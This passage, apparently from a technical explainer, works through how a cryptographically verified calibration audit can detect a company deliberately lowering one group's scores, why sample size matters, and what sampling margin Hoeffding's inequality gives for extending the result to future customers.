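The audit can detect a problem only where it has data. Suppose the company has lowered the scores of one group of customers to about 20%, although the model is right for about 90% of them. In the 20% band, the audit data contains 40 ordinary examples, of which the model gets 8 right, and 10 from the targeted group, of which it gets 9 right. Accuracy in the band is then 17/50, or 34%, so the model fails if the largest gap allowed is 10 points. If the band has only one example from the group, and the model gets it right, accuracy is 9/41, or 22%, and the model passes. Rabanser and colleagues found the same effect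 when they removed examples of the affected group from their reference data.

An auditor who suspects discrimination against a particular group should collect many examples from it, but the cryptographic proof covers only those reference examples. Extending the result to future customers requires a margin for sampling error, which by Hoeffding's inequality is 19 percentage points for a band of 50 examples at 95% confidence. A failed audit doesn't prove dishonesty, since a model trained honestly can also be badly calibrated. A passed audit applies only to the committed weights, so customers would need a further proof with each answer to know that the company is using the same model.
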